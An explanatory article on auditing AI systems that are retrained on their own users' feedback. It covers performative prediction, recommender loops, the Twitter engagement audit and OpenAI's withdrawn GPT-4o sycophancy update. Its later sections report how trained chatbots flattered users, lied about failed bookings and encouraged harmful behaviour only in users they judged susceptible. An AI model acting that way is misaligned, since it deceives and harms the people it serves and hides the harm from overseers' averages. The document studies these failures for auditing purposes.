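# Choosing the system boundary when auditing AI optimisation loops

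## What an AI audit covers and what an optimisation loop is

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system against stated claims or standards, done so that others can hold someone accountable for the result. An auditor might check whether a hiring tool treats men and women alike, or whether a chatbot refuses to help make weapons. Often the auditor examines only the model, the trained program that turns an input into an output. The wider system also includes the people who use the model, the records of what they did, the training process that turns those records into the next model, and the staff who decide which version to release. These parts often form a loop, in which each release shapes the data used to train the next. A model can pass every test an auditor gives it while the loop around it does harm, so the auditor has to decide how much of the loop to examine.

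### Audits and evaluations

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for auditors of all kinds of organisation, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria. For AI, *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) defines an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that pertain to a system. It adopts this definition from *Auditing AI* (2026), a book by a group of researchers called the Marquand House Collective.

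An evaluation is any measurement of an AI system's behaviour or ability. A score on a set of mathematics problems is an evaluation even if nobody has made a claim about the system's mathematical ability, and it becomes audit evidence once there is such a claim to compare it with. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable systems, also distinguishes verification, which means confirming that one particular claim is true, such as how much computing power a training run used. Independence also matters, but sources disagree about how much. ISO counts a check that an organisation runs on itself as an internal audit. Diakopoulos prefers to call it an "evaluation" or "assurance" exercise if the product team does the checking.

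An audit's finding can depend on the standard it applies. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in the American criminal justice system to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, meaning that it more often gave a high-risk rating to those who did not go on to reoffend. The tool's developer replied that COMPAS was calibrated, meaning that people with the same score were equally likely to reoffend regardless of race. The two evaluations supported opposite audit findings, which could happen without either side making a calculation error.

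### The boundary of an audit

The system boundary separates what an auditor examines from what the auditor takes as given. The auditor can draw it around at least four objects, each wider than the one before.

The narrowest boundary is the model. The auditor sends it inputs and studies the outputs or, with deeper access, inspects the numerical weights set in training. The next boundary is the application, which combines the model with its standing instructions, filters, memory and tools. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that the same model can pose quite different risks after a company switches on a new tool or relaxes a filter, so a finding about the model alone may not hold for the product.

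A wider boundary includes the deployment and its users. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) note that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes road layout, speed limits and weather. They contrast this with safety work on large language models, which typically looks at properties that aren't specific to one application, such as the ability to evade human control. For an AI assistant, the context is mostly people. Vadlamani and colleagues list human-AI interaction as a separate audit target, which covers how users understand the output, how far they trust it, and what feedback loops result. They acknowledge that the field has no good benchmarks for this and that it is unclear where to start.

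The developer is the widest of the four. A developer-level assessment covers a company's models, its internal use of them and its safeguards together, including systems the public never sees.

An audit's boundary also includes a period of time, which is easier to overlook. ISO defines audit scope as the "extent and boundaries of an audit", and a note adds that the scope generally includes the period covered, as well as locations, units, activities and processes. (ISO published a new edition in May 2026, and the 2025 draft for it kept this wording.) A financial audit covers a year of accounts, but an AI auditor who tests a model on one afternoon has covered only the model as it was that afternoon, and how long the finding holds depends on how fast things change. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a different frequency for each kind of claim: a deep review once or twice a year for governance and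 safety culture, a review after each training run or release, and continuous automated monitoring for the product's live configuration and its users' behaviour. Some effects have to be observed over a long period however often reviews take place, and Diakopoulos warns that these can frustrate auditing altogether.

### An assistant retrained every week

An optimisation loop is a repeated process in which people or machines measure results and the measurements change what they do next. For example, a company might retrain its chat assistant each week on users' ratings.

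1. On Monday the company releases model *t*. During the week people ask it questions and press thumbs-up or thumbs-down under the answers.
2. On Saturday the company adds the new ratings to the old ones and fits a reward model to them. This is a second model, which takes a question and an answer and predicts how users would rate that answer.
3. On Sunday a training run adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher with the reward model.
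4. On Monday the company releases model *t* + 1, and people begin to rate that.

The thumbs are both the loop's measurement and its proxy, the measurable quantity that the loop improves in place of what people want, which is presumably answers that are correct and leave them better off. Sunday's training run adds a second proxy, because it uses the reward model's prediction of what a user would press instead of direct user feedback. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) makes this second gap measurable by using a much larger "gold" reward model in place of human raters. Researchers can then compare the trained proxy with what it stands for, but a company with real users can't make the same comparison because it has no gold model.

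Sunday's run is the loop's update. In the usual form of this technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the run looks for the assistant $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r_t(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ is the assistant's answer, and $r_t$ is the rating that week $t$'s reward model predicts. The second term measures how far the assistant's answers have moved from those of a reference model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised.

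The run is itself a loop, the inner one. At each step, the assistant produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly. The reward model stays the same throughout. The weekly cycle of release, rating and retraining is an outer loop, which is a slower loop that adjusts or selects the products of a faster one. There may well be an even slower loop outside it, for example if managers look at subscription figures every quarter and then replace the thumbs ratings with a five-star scale, or keep whichever of three candidate models retained the most customers.

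How much protection a safeguard provides depends on which loop one looks at. One example is the penalty for moving away from the reference model, since Sunday's formula looks the same whichever reference model the company uses. If the company always uses the original model, the penalty restrains how far the assistant moves over a year. If it uses last week's model, the penalty restrains each week's step but not the total of those steps.

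The training loop in this example has precedents. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes mixing new comparisons with old ones, training new reward models on the mixture, and then training new assistants on those reward models. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that this cycle typically ran weekly. The raters in that work were crowdworkers with no stake in the answers, not members of the public, so it is a precedent for the example's training process but not for its users. More recently, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which the preference data, safety policies and reward models all keep changing.

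Developers have a reason to keep the rounds of such loops short. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that updating the model periodically gives better results than collecting all the data from the starting model, and that shorter rounds increase both the gain and the computation required. In the paper's periodic scheme, each round restarts training from the original model, but the rounds are still linked because the newest model writes the answers that people then choose between.

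Suppose an auditor asks model *t* a fixed set of a thousand questions. This is a local test, which tests one component, usually the model, while holding everything around it fixed. Suppose also that a new model passes if it agrees with users' false beliefs at most one percentage point more often than its predecessor did. Over half a year, 26 weekly releases could each pass while the rate rises by 26 points. A fixed limit on the rate would catch that rise, as long as the thousand questions still resemble what people ask.

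### Optimising systems without an optimiser

Over a year, the weekly loop may change the assistant a lot in some direction. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target states from any starting point in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when disturbed along the way. This definition doesn't require an agent directing the system.

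Flint's smallest example is a program that finds the square root of two by making $(x^2-2)^2$ as small as possible. It starts from an estimate of 1, where the slope is −4, moves a thousandth of that amount downhill to 1.004, and repeats. If someone changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running, it takes some extra steps but still ends at 1.41421. Most software would not recover from that kind of change. (Flint slightly overstates the size of the basin, the set of starting points that lead to the answer, by including every number the computer can represent. With this step size, starting at −1 leads to the negative root, and starting at 100 produces ever larger values.) Builders putting up a house behave similarly, since they will rebuild a wall in the morning if someone takes it down overnight. A satellite isn't an optimising system, because it stays in its new orbit after being pushed.

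In the program, the code that does the work is separate from the number it works on. A robot that moves a vase is separate from the vase in the same way. Flint calls this property duality and treats it as a matter of degree, with a tree among the least dual systems. A tree that loses a branch keeps growing towards its full size, but no part of it does the optimising while the rest undergoes it. Its DNA can't be singled out as the optimiser, because every cell carries a copy and a strand does nothing without the machinery of the cell and the water and energy that the whole tree collects. Flint makes the same point about a person who is trying to earn money. That person needs a working liver, but asking whether the liver is the optimiser is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. The definition describes only how the whole system moves, so it doesn't require any part to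 represent or want the target.

The weekly assistant could be a system of this kind. Users might tend to give flattery a thumbs-up, and an engineer might notice and train it out of model 12. If the ratings still favour flattery, the training runs for models 13, 14 and 15 may bring it back, much as the square-root program recovers from a bad estimate. This could happen even if nobody at the company wanted a flattering assistant. Model 12 may have no goals, in which case an auditor who searched it for a hidden aim would be right to find none.

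The definition has limits for this purpose. It covers a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, so an auditor cannot use it to judge whether a system is dangerous. Flint also assumes a closed system, while a company's assistant gains new users and new competitors every month. An optimisation loop need not be an optimising system in Flint's sense, because it can measure and update for years while only wandering or swinging back and forth. To find out whether it is one, someone has to watch the loop over several rounds, preferably after disturbing it.

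### What a local test can say about a loop

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask or answer a safety question about a model alone, because safety depends on the setting in which people use it. In their main example, a phishing email may say only that a project deadline is close and that the recipient should open a link. The harmful content is on the linked web page, which the model never sees. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

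Their essay mainly concerns misuse, and they think the argument applies to accidents, bias and similar failures "though less strongly". They grant that some outputs, such as sexual abuse material involving children, are bad in any setting. They do not call model tests useless, and would keep red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply, accepts many of their points but objects to making the claim so general. It argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or the deployment, and that deciding which requires judgement.

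In the phishing case, the model stays the same and the tester lacks a fact about the world at the moment of the request. In the weekly assistant, the surroundings also change the model, so the version tested today will be replaced in seven days. The added uncertainty does not always mean more harm. Users' complaints might lead to the correction of a fault that the auditor found on Monday, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that strong controls around a model with worrying tendencies can keep the risk low. Either a pass or a fail on a local test can therefore mislead an auditor about the loop.

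Still, auditors mostly have local tests to work with. These tests are cheap and repeatable, and a company can run one before a release rather than after the damage is done. But an auditor needs to know when a pass on a local test is evidence about the loop.

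## Recommender systems retrained on behaviour they have shaped

A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or products each person sees, usually by predicting what that person will click, watch or buy. If a video site predicts that people will watch a clip for a long time, it shows the clip more prominently, and they watch more of it partly because it is prominent. The site then retrains its system on those viewing times, which the previous version helped to produce. An auditor who tests the new version on the same records may find its predictions accurate without learning how much of the viewing the system caused.

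### Predictions that change what they predict

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their opening example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default on a loan and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast that a road will be clear can instead make that outcome less likely, because drivers who hear it crowd onto the road.

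In their survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. For an outcome between 0 and 1, a continuous curve of outcomes plotted against forecasts must meet the diagonal line where the two are equal. But a forecast can come true by causing the outcome it predicts, and that outcome may be bad.

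The standard theory of machine learning assumes that the source of the data stays fixed. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which describes the data that appear once someone deploys a model with parameters $\theta$. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss, or error, on one observation $z$, then its performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

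$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that this model produces, so retraining can return the same model. A company can check stability with data it already has by training the best replacement it can and testing whether it beats the current model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that checking optimality is harder because current data generally contain no information about how people would behave under a different model. They compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a company collects under such a model never contradict it.

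### A worked example of retraining

Suppose that a site's model makes a single prediction, the average number of minutes that a visitor will watch each day. If the prediction is 0, visitors watch 10 minutes. Each extra minute in the prediction leads the site to promote its videos more heavily, which adds *e* minutes of viewing. Average viewing is therefore 10 + *e* times the last prediction. Every week the company trains a new model, which predicts the average it has just observed. (Perdomo and colleagues use this example in a proof, with 1 in place of 10, and Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, describes watch-time prediction with an equation of the same form.)

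| Week | Prediction if *e* = 0.5 | Viewing that follows | Prediction if *e* = 1.1 | Viewing that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 21 |
| 3 | 15 | 17.5 | 21 | 33.1 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 33.1 | 46.41 |

With *e* = 0.5, the predictions approach 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. With *e* = 1.1, they grow without limit, and the twenty-ninth retrained model would predict more minutes than there are in a day. Real viewing would level off long before that, so the linear response can describe only the early weeks.

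Suppose an auditor sets aside a random tenth of each week's visitors, keeps their records out of the training data, and tests the new model on those records. This held-out test is the usual check that a model has learned a pattern rather than just memorised its training records. In week 2 of the *e* = 1.1 case, the held-out visitors and the rest both watch 21 minutes on average, the new model predicts 21, and it passes. A week later both groups watch 33.1 minutes, the next model predicts 33.1, and it passes too. Apart from sampling error, every model passes in both cases, and would for any other value of *e*, because the held-out visitors used the same site as everyone else.

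It would help to wait a week and compare each prediction with the viewing that follows its release. Measured this way, the error grows from 11 minutes to 12.1 and 13.3 if *e* is 1.1, and shrinks from 5 minutes to 2.5 and 1.25 if *e* is 0.5. Vadlamani and colleagues propose continuously checking whether deployed systems violate set limits, and a limit on this delayed error could expose the runaway loop.

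Even the delayed test finds nothing once the *e* = 0.5 loop has settled. The model predicts 20 minutes, people watch for 20 minutes, and retraining changes nothing, yet they watch twice as long as they did at the start. They may have found videos they enjoy, or the site may have become harder to leave. An auditor can't tell which from viewing times, and would need early records or a group of visitors whose videos the model didn't promote just to find the original 10-minute figure.

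### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for retraining to converge, which uses three quantities. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. They measure that movement by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance over which someone would have to shift the observations to turn one distribution into the other. The number $\gamma$ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

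$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

and each round then shrinks the remaining distance to that model to at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ of what it was. In the viewing example, $\varepsilon$ is *e*. With squared error $\gamma$ equals $\beta$, so the condition is that *e* is below 1. At *e* = 0.5 the distance to 20 halves every week.

If any one of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose an outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half, and 0 otherwise. The retrained model then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated loan applicants who change their records to get a better credit score, using real credit data but an assumed rule for how applicants respond. Retraining settled near the optimal model when applicants responded weakly, and swung back and forth when they responded strongly.

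"Performative Prediction" also proves that, under similar conditions, stable and optimal models lie close together when the data respond only weakly to the model. This is reassuring about prediction error, but not about the effect on users. In the worked example, viewing doubles even though the settled model's predictions are exactly right on average.

Hardt proves, however, that retraining can converge even when the model's influence is very large, if the company adds a penalty on large predictions to the training objective (a form of regularisation). With his formula and a penalty of 0.5, each new prediction in the *e* = 1.1 case is the observed average divided by 1.5. The predictions start at 0, rise to 6.7, 11.6 and 15.1, and approach 25 minutes a day. Visitors then watch 37.5 minutes, so the settled model's prediction is a third too low. It could therefore fail the held-out test that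 every runaway model passed, which would lead an auditor relying on that test to prefer the loop that grows without limit.

Hardt argues that this kind of retraining finds what he calls the stable signal, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, such as a video's quality. If feedback is equally strong for every video, the settled predictions are proportional to that signal and rank the videos correctly, but if its strength varies, they may not. Suppose the penalty is again 0.5, and that people would watch one video for 10 minutes and another for 6 without the model's influence. If *e* is 0.5 for the better video and 1.1 for the other, Hardt's formula gives settled predictions of 10 and 15. The system then ranks the worse video higher because promotion has more effect on it.

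Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback from three successive models. In the unpenalised example, an auditor with access to the company's old models would see predictions of 10, 21 and 33.1, and could divide the second increase, 12.1, by the first, 11, to get 1.1. This works only if nothing else is changing. On a site with no feedback, visitors might watch 10, 15 and then 17.5 minutes because the evenings are getting longer. The site's three models would match those of the *e* = 0.5 loop exactly, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the system had caused the increase.

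### Learning and steering

A company can lower its performative risk in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning means predicting people's present behaviour better. Steering means moving people towards behaviour that allows a lower loss, for example because it is easier to predict.

A biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues, recast here as a news site with two groups of readers, shows the difference. The model predicts that readers who like politics will click on a political story with probability 0.5 + *θ*, and the others with probability 0.5 − *θ*. The actual probabilities are 0.5 + (0.2 + 0.2*θ*) and 0.5 − (0.2 + 0.2*θ*). A larger *θ* therefore increases both the predicted difference between the groups and the actual one.

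The stable model has *θ* = 0.25. It predicts that 75% of one group and 25% of the other will click, which is what happens, and its average squared error is 0.1875. The optimal model has *θ* = 1/3. It predicts 83% and 17% when the true figures are 77% and 23%, but its error is lower, at 0.1833, because the readers have become more predictable. On data from before its release, its error would be 0.1944. The stable model would therefore do better in a test on existing data, but the optimal model would do better in a live trial that compared errors after release, even though it exaggerates the difference between readers and increases it.

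A stricter accuracy test may not help. An auditor could ask for multicalibration, which requires predictions to match average outcomes within many overlapping groups as well as overall. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can meet this standard on the data it produces and still have the highest possible performative risk.

### The same learner inside an outer loop

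A training process might produce such steering without anyone asking for it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when this happens. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. They call an incentive to cause such a change hidden if the learning algorithm does not act on it, and they wanted to know what would reveal it.

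Researchers built small environments, called unit tests, in which a learner could improve its results by changing its future inputs. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average 0, so the best predictions are both 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes easy to predict. Predicting that high adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error immediately, and any gain comes later. A learner trained by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts its predictions to reduce the error on the current step, passed the test because it did not make such predictions.

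The researchers then put the same learner inside an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many copies in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The measure of error stayed the same, but large populations often failed the test. A copy that happened to predict above 0.5 had easier numbers to predict afterwards, so it could score well and spread through the population. Shorter intervals and larger populations made failure more common.

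The other unit test was a game in which the learner's reward depends on its present move and its previous one. Defecting earns half a point more immediately but loses a whole point on the next move. A learner that counts only the present reward should always defect, so cooperation is a sign that the learner is giving up immediate reward to improve its future situation. The basic learner defected as expected, and adding the outer loop led to cooperation. However, a common method called Q-learning cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs without an outer loop. Its present move usually matched its last one, so it attributed the rewards of earlier cooperation to cooperating now. An auditor therefore can't rule out the problem just by showing that a system has no outer loop.

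Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users whose interests the top article matched became more likely to return. The researchers trained the recommender, a very small neural network, 20 times with population-based training as an outer loop and 20 times without it. With the outer loop, accuracy improved faster, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed more quickly, typically until a single type of user dominated. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with the outer loop produced more drift than equally accurate ones trained without it, though at low accuracy they produced less. Because drift was built into the simulation, the results could show only that an outer loop makes drift worse, not that real users drift in this way.

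They proposed context swapping as a remedy, which moves each learner among several copies of the environment so that any change it causes benefits a different learner. This reduced undesirable behaviour to near the baseline in most versions of the unit tests, but it didn't work in the recommender simulation. Later theory explains the mechanism more clearly, since Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's concept of steering includes the behaviour that the outer loop selected. Hardt's penalty makes repeated refitting converge, but an outer loop that keeps whichever models do best after they have acted on users is a different problem.

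### Engagement ranking at Twitter

Commercial platforms have outer loops of roughly this kind. They run A/B tests, which give different ranking algorithms to different users, to find the algorithms that keep the most users coming back. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examined what one such platform showed people.

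They audited Twitter, now called X, after registering their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely a user was to engage with them, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes. Over two weeks in February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked timeline while hiding them from view. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

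The table gives the difference between the ranked timeline and the chronological one, in standard deviations of the chronological timeline.

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own out-group | −0.17 |
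| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Most of these differences are small by the usual standards of psychology, though those for anger are larger. The ranked timeline made readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, since platforms want people to return.

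Milli and colleagues report that, in Twitter's internal randomised experiments, the ranked timeline did better by the company's own measure, increasing the time people spent on the platform. Participants in their own study, however, only slightly preferred its tweets overall to those in the chronological timeline, and liked its political tweets less. An auditor who checked only how well the model predicted replies and retweets could miss this, because even a model that predicts replies perfectly may show people tweets they don't want to see.

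Replacing the measurement also has drawbacks. Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether that person wanted to see more like them. This timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side than Twitter's did, but about as much towards the other side. With so few tweets to choose from, the exercise couldn't show what a platform might achieve by ranking all its content this way.

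Participants were younger than Twitter users in a national election survey (53% were aged 18 to 34, against 33%) and more often Democrats. A more serious limitation for studying loops is that the study captured a single moment, so it didn't measure what happens after people respond to a timeline and the platform uses those responses. The algorithm also influences the chronological timeline, because people tend to follow accounts it has shown them, and authors may learn to write what it favours. If the ranking has already made chronological timelines angrier, comparing the two timelines understates its total effect. On the other hand, the changes in how readers felt about their opponents may not have lasted.

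In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) labelled the basic human values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users of the same platform and examined how these related to how much the ranked feed amplified each post. They attribute the feed's misalignment with users' values to tensions between values in engagement itself. If they are right, predicting engagement more accurately wouldn't remove the misalignment and might reproduce it more faithfully.

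### Effects over repeated rounds

A simulation can follow a loop for much longer than a two-week survey can, but it has to assume how people respond. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, used Amazon purchase data to compare several recommendation algorithms over time. They found that the feedback loop made each customer's purchases more diverse, but reduced diversity across customers as a group and concentrated demand on a few popular items. With some algorithms, customers' purchases also became steadily more alike.

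These findings are compatible. Suppose ten customers each buy a different product. If a recommender then persuades all of them to add the same lamp and phone case, each customer buys three kinds of product instead of one, but the lamp and phone case account for two-thirds of all sales. An auditor who looked at customers one at a time would report that the recommender had increased diversity.

Some evidence from real platforms shows weaker effects than the simulations might suggest. Milli and colleagues cite studies which found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had suspected that YouTube's recommendations drew viewers towards extreme political videos. They also cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues (2023), which found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect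 on users' hostility towards the other political side, measured between two weeks and three months after the experiment began.

This is evidence against a large, quick effect on individual users' attitudes. It is less informative about the whole loop because, as Milli and colleagues point out, the experiment didn't cover changes in what people post. If people across a platform write angrier posts because the ranking favours such posts, a user who switches to a different feed still reads some of them, so comparing that user with others can miss part of the harm.

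## Chatbots and sales agents trained on approval

A recommender system chooses among posts and videos that people have made, but a chatbot writes its own answers, so training it on users' approval changes the content itself. The approval also depends on the model, as in performative prediction, because users can rate only the answers it gives them.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it made the model too flattering and agreeable. The company's two published explanations give an unusually full record of the tests the update had passed. Experiments with simulated users and customers suggest that training on approval can produce worse faults than flattery, and that standard tests can miss them.

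### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the two explanations, staff often tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated that for launch. The last stage of training was reinforcement learning, as in the weekly assistant's Sunday run, but with several reward signals instead of one. Some signals reward correctness or safety and others reward answers that users like, so the model's behaviour depends on how the signals are weighted.

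The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets the chatbot draw on earlier conversations. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

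Suppose, for example, that the main signal takes 2 points off a flattering answer, the thumbs signal adds 1.5, and another change adds 1. An honest answer still scores higher with either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer scores half a point higher.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. As well as flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night staff changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

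### The tests it passed

The update had gone through several kinds of test, and each left out a different part of the loop.

| Test | What it examined | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of single training changes | One change at a time | Their combined effect |
| Offline evaluations | Answers to prepared questions, including maths, coding and chat | Users' reactions, and sycophancy in enough depth |
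| Spot checks | How the whole model felt to experienced staff | Ordinary users over weeks or months |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly help given to malicious users, plus topics such as suicide | Harm from agreeing with well-meaning users |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Whether the answers deserved approval |

The A/B test had the widest boundary because it covered real people using the product. But it measured thumbs ratings, which were now one of the training signals too. A model trained to earn favourable ratings will tend to do well on such a test whether or not its answers are any good, so including users within the boundary didn't help much.

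The test was probably also too short. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company relied too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone who enjoys flattery on the first day may be tired of it, or dependent on it, by the thirtieth.

OpenAI reports that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for it. It weighed the testers' impressions against good scores and happy users, and released the update.

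The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, gives a less flattering account. A candidate called "HH" won the A/B tests because its users came back more often. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone warned that it was too sycophantic, but management approved it anyway. The two accounts imply different remedies. A sycophancy test might have turned a vague unease into evidence, but if the testers had already named the fault, the company lacked a rule that let them stop a release. An auditor would need the records of the launch decision, not just tests of the model, to find out which account is right.

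OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to give spot checks more weight, offer some updates to volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes. Most of these are checks on a finished model. In its first explanation, OpenAI also promised changes to the loop itself, including different training techniques and more weight on users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction would be a better proxy than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, though users can be satisfied for months with a chatbot that is bad for them.

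Restoring the previous version undid only the latest update, and The Decoder notes that the restored version had sycophancy problems of its own. In March, a month before that update, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the Times investigation. A test that compared each new release with its predecessor would therefore have used a baseline that was already too agreeable.

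The Times found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. Case reports like these can't establish how many of the crises a less agreeable chatbot would have prevented, or how much the April update contributed in the few days it was live.

There was also a slower loop around the training. The Decoder reports that daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of ChatGPT's success. In October 2025 OpenAI brought back a warmer tone because users missed GPT-4o's friendliness, and its head of product wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Even if engineers removed thumbs ratings from training, users' preference for a warm chatbot could still shape the next model through targets like that one.

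### Learning which users reward bad advice

Some months before the incident, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had built a small version of such a loop for *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model whose developer had already trained it to behave safely. In each round, it talked to users simulated by another language model, which rated its answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

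The study used four settings. In the first, the chatbot acted as a therapist for people who wanted encouragement to drink, gamble or steal. In the second, it tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. The third involved people wondering whether to try something harmful for the first time, and the fourth involved people asking about politics.

At first every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that the chatbot could get a good rating from them by behaving harmfully. Within a few rounds it was encouraging people's addictions, agreeing with extreme political views and telling customers that failed bookings had gone through. Three sizes of Gemma-2, another family of open models, also became much more harmful after the same training.

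Most real people presumably don't reward a therapist for encouraging them to steal, so the researchers made only a fraction of the therapy users respond that way, and described those users to the chatbot as gullible or overdependent. Even when the fraction was 2%, the chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to those users while behaving properly with the rest.

To illustrate the incentive, suppose that susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, and everyone else does the reverse. If 2% of users are susceptible, a chatbot that is honest with everyone averages 8.9, and one that encourages everyone averages 4.1. A chatbot that encourages only the susceptible users and is honest with the rest averages 9. This is only a tenth of a point better than being honest with everyone, so a manager watching average satisfaction would hardly notice the change. The chatbot can still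 learn this behaviour because it is trained on individual conversations.

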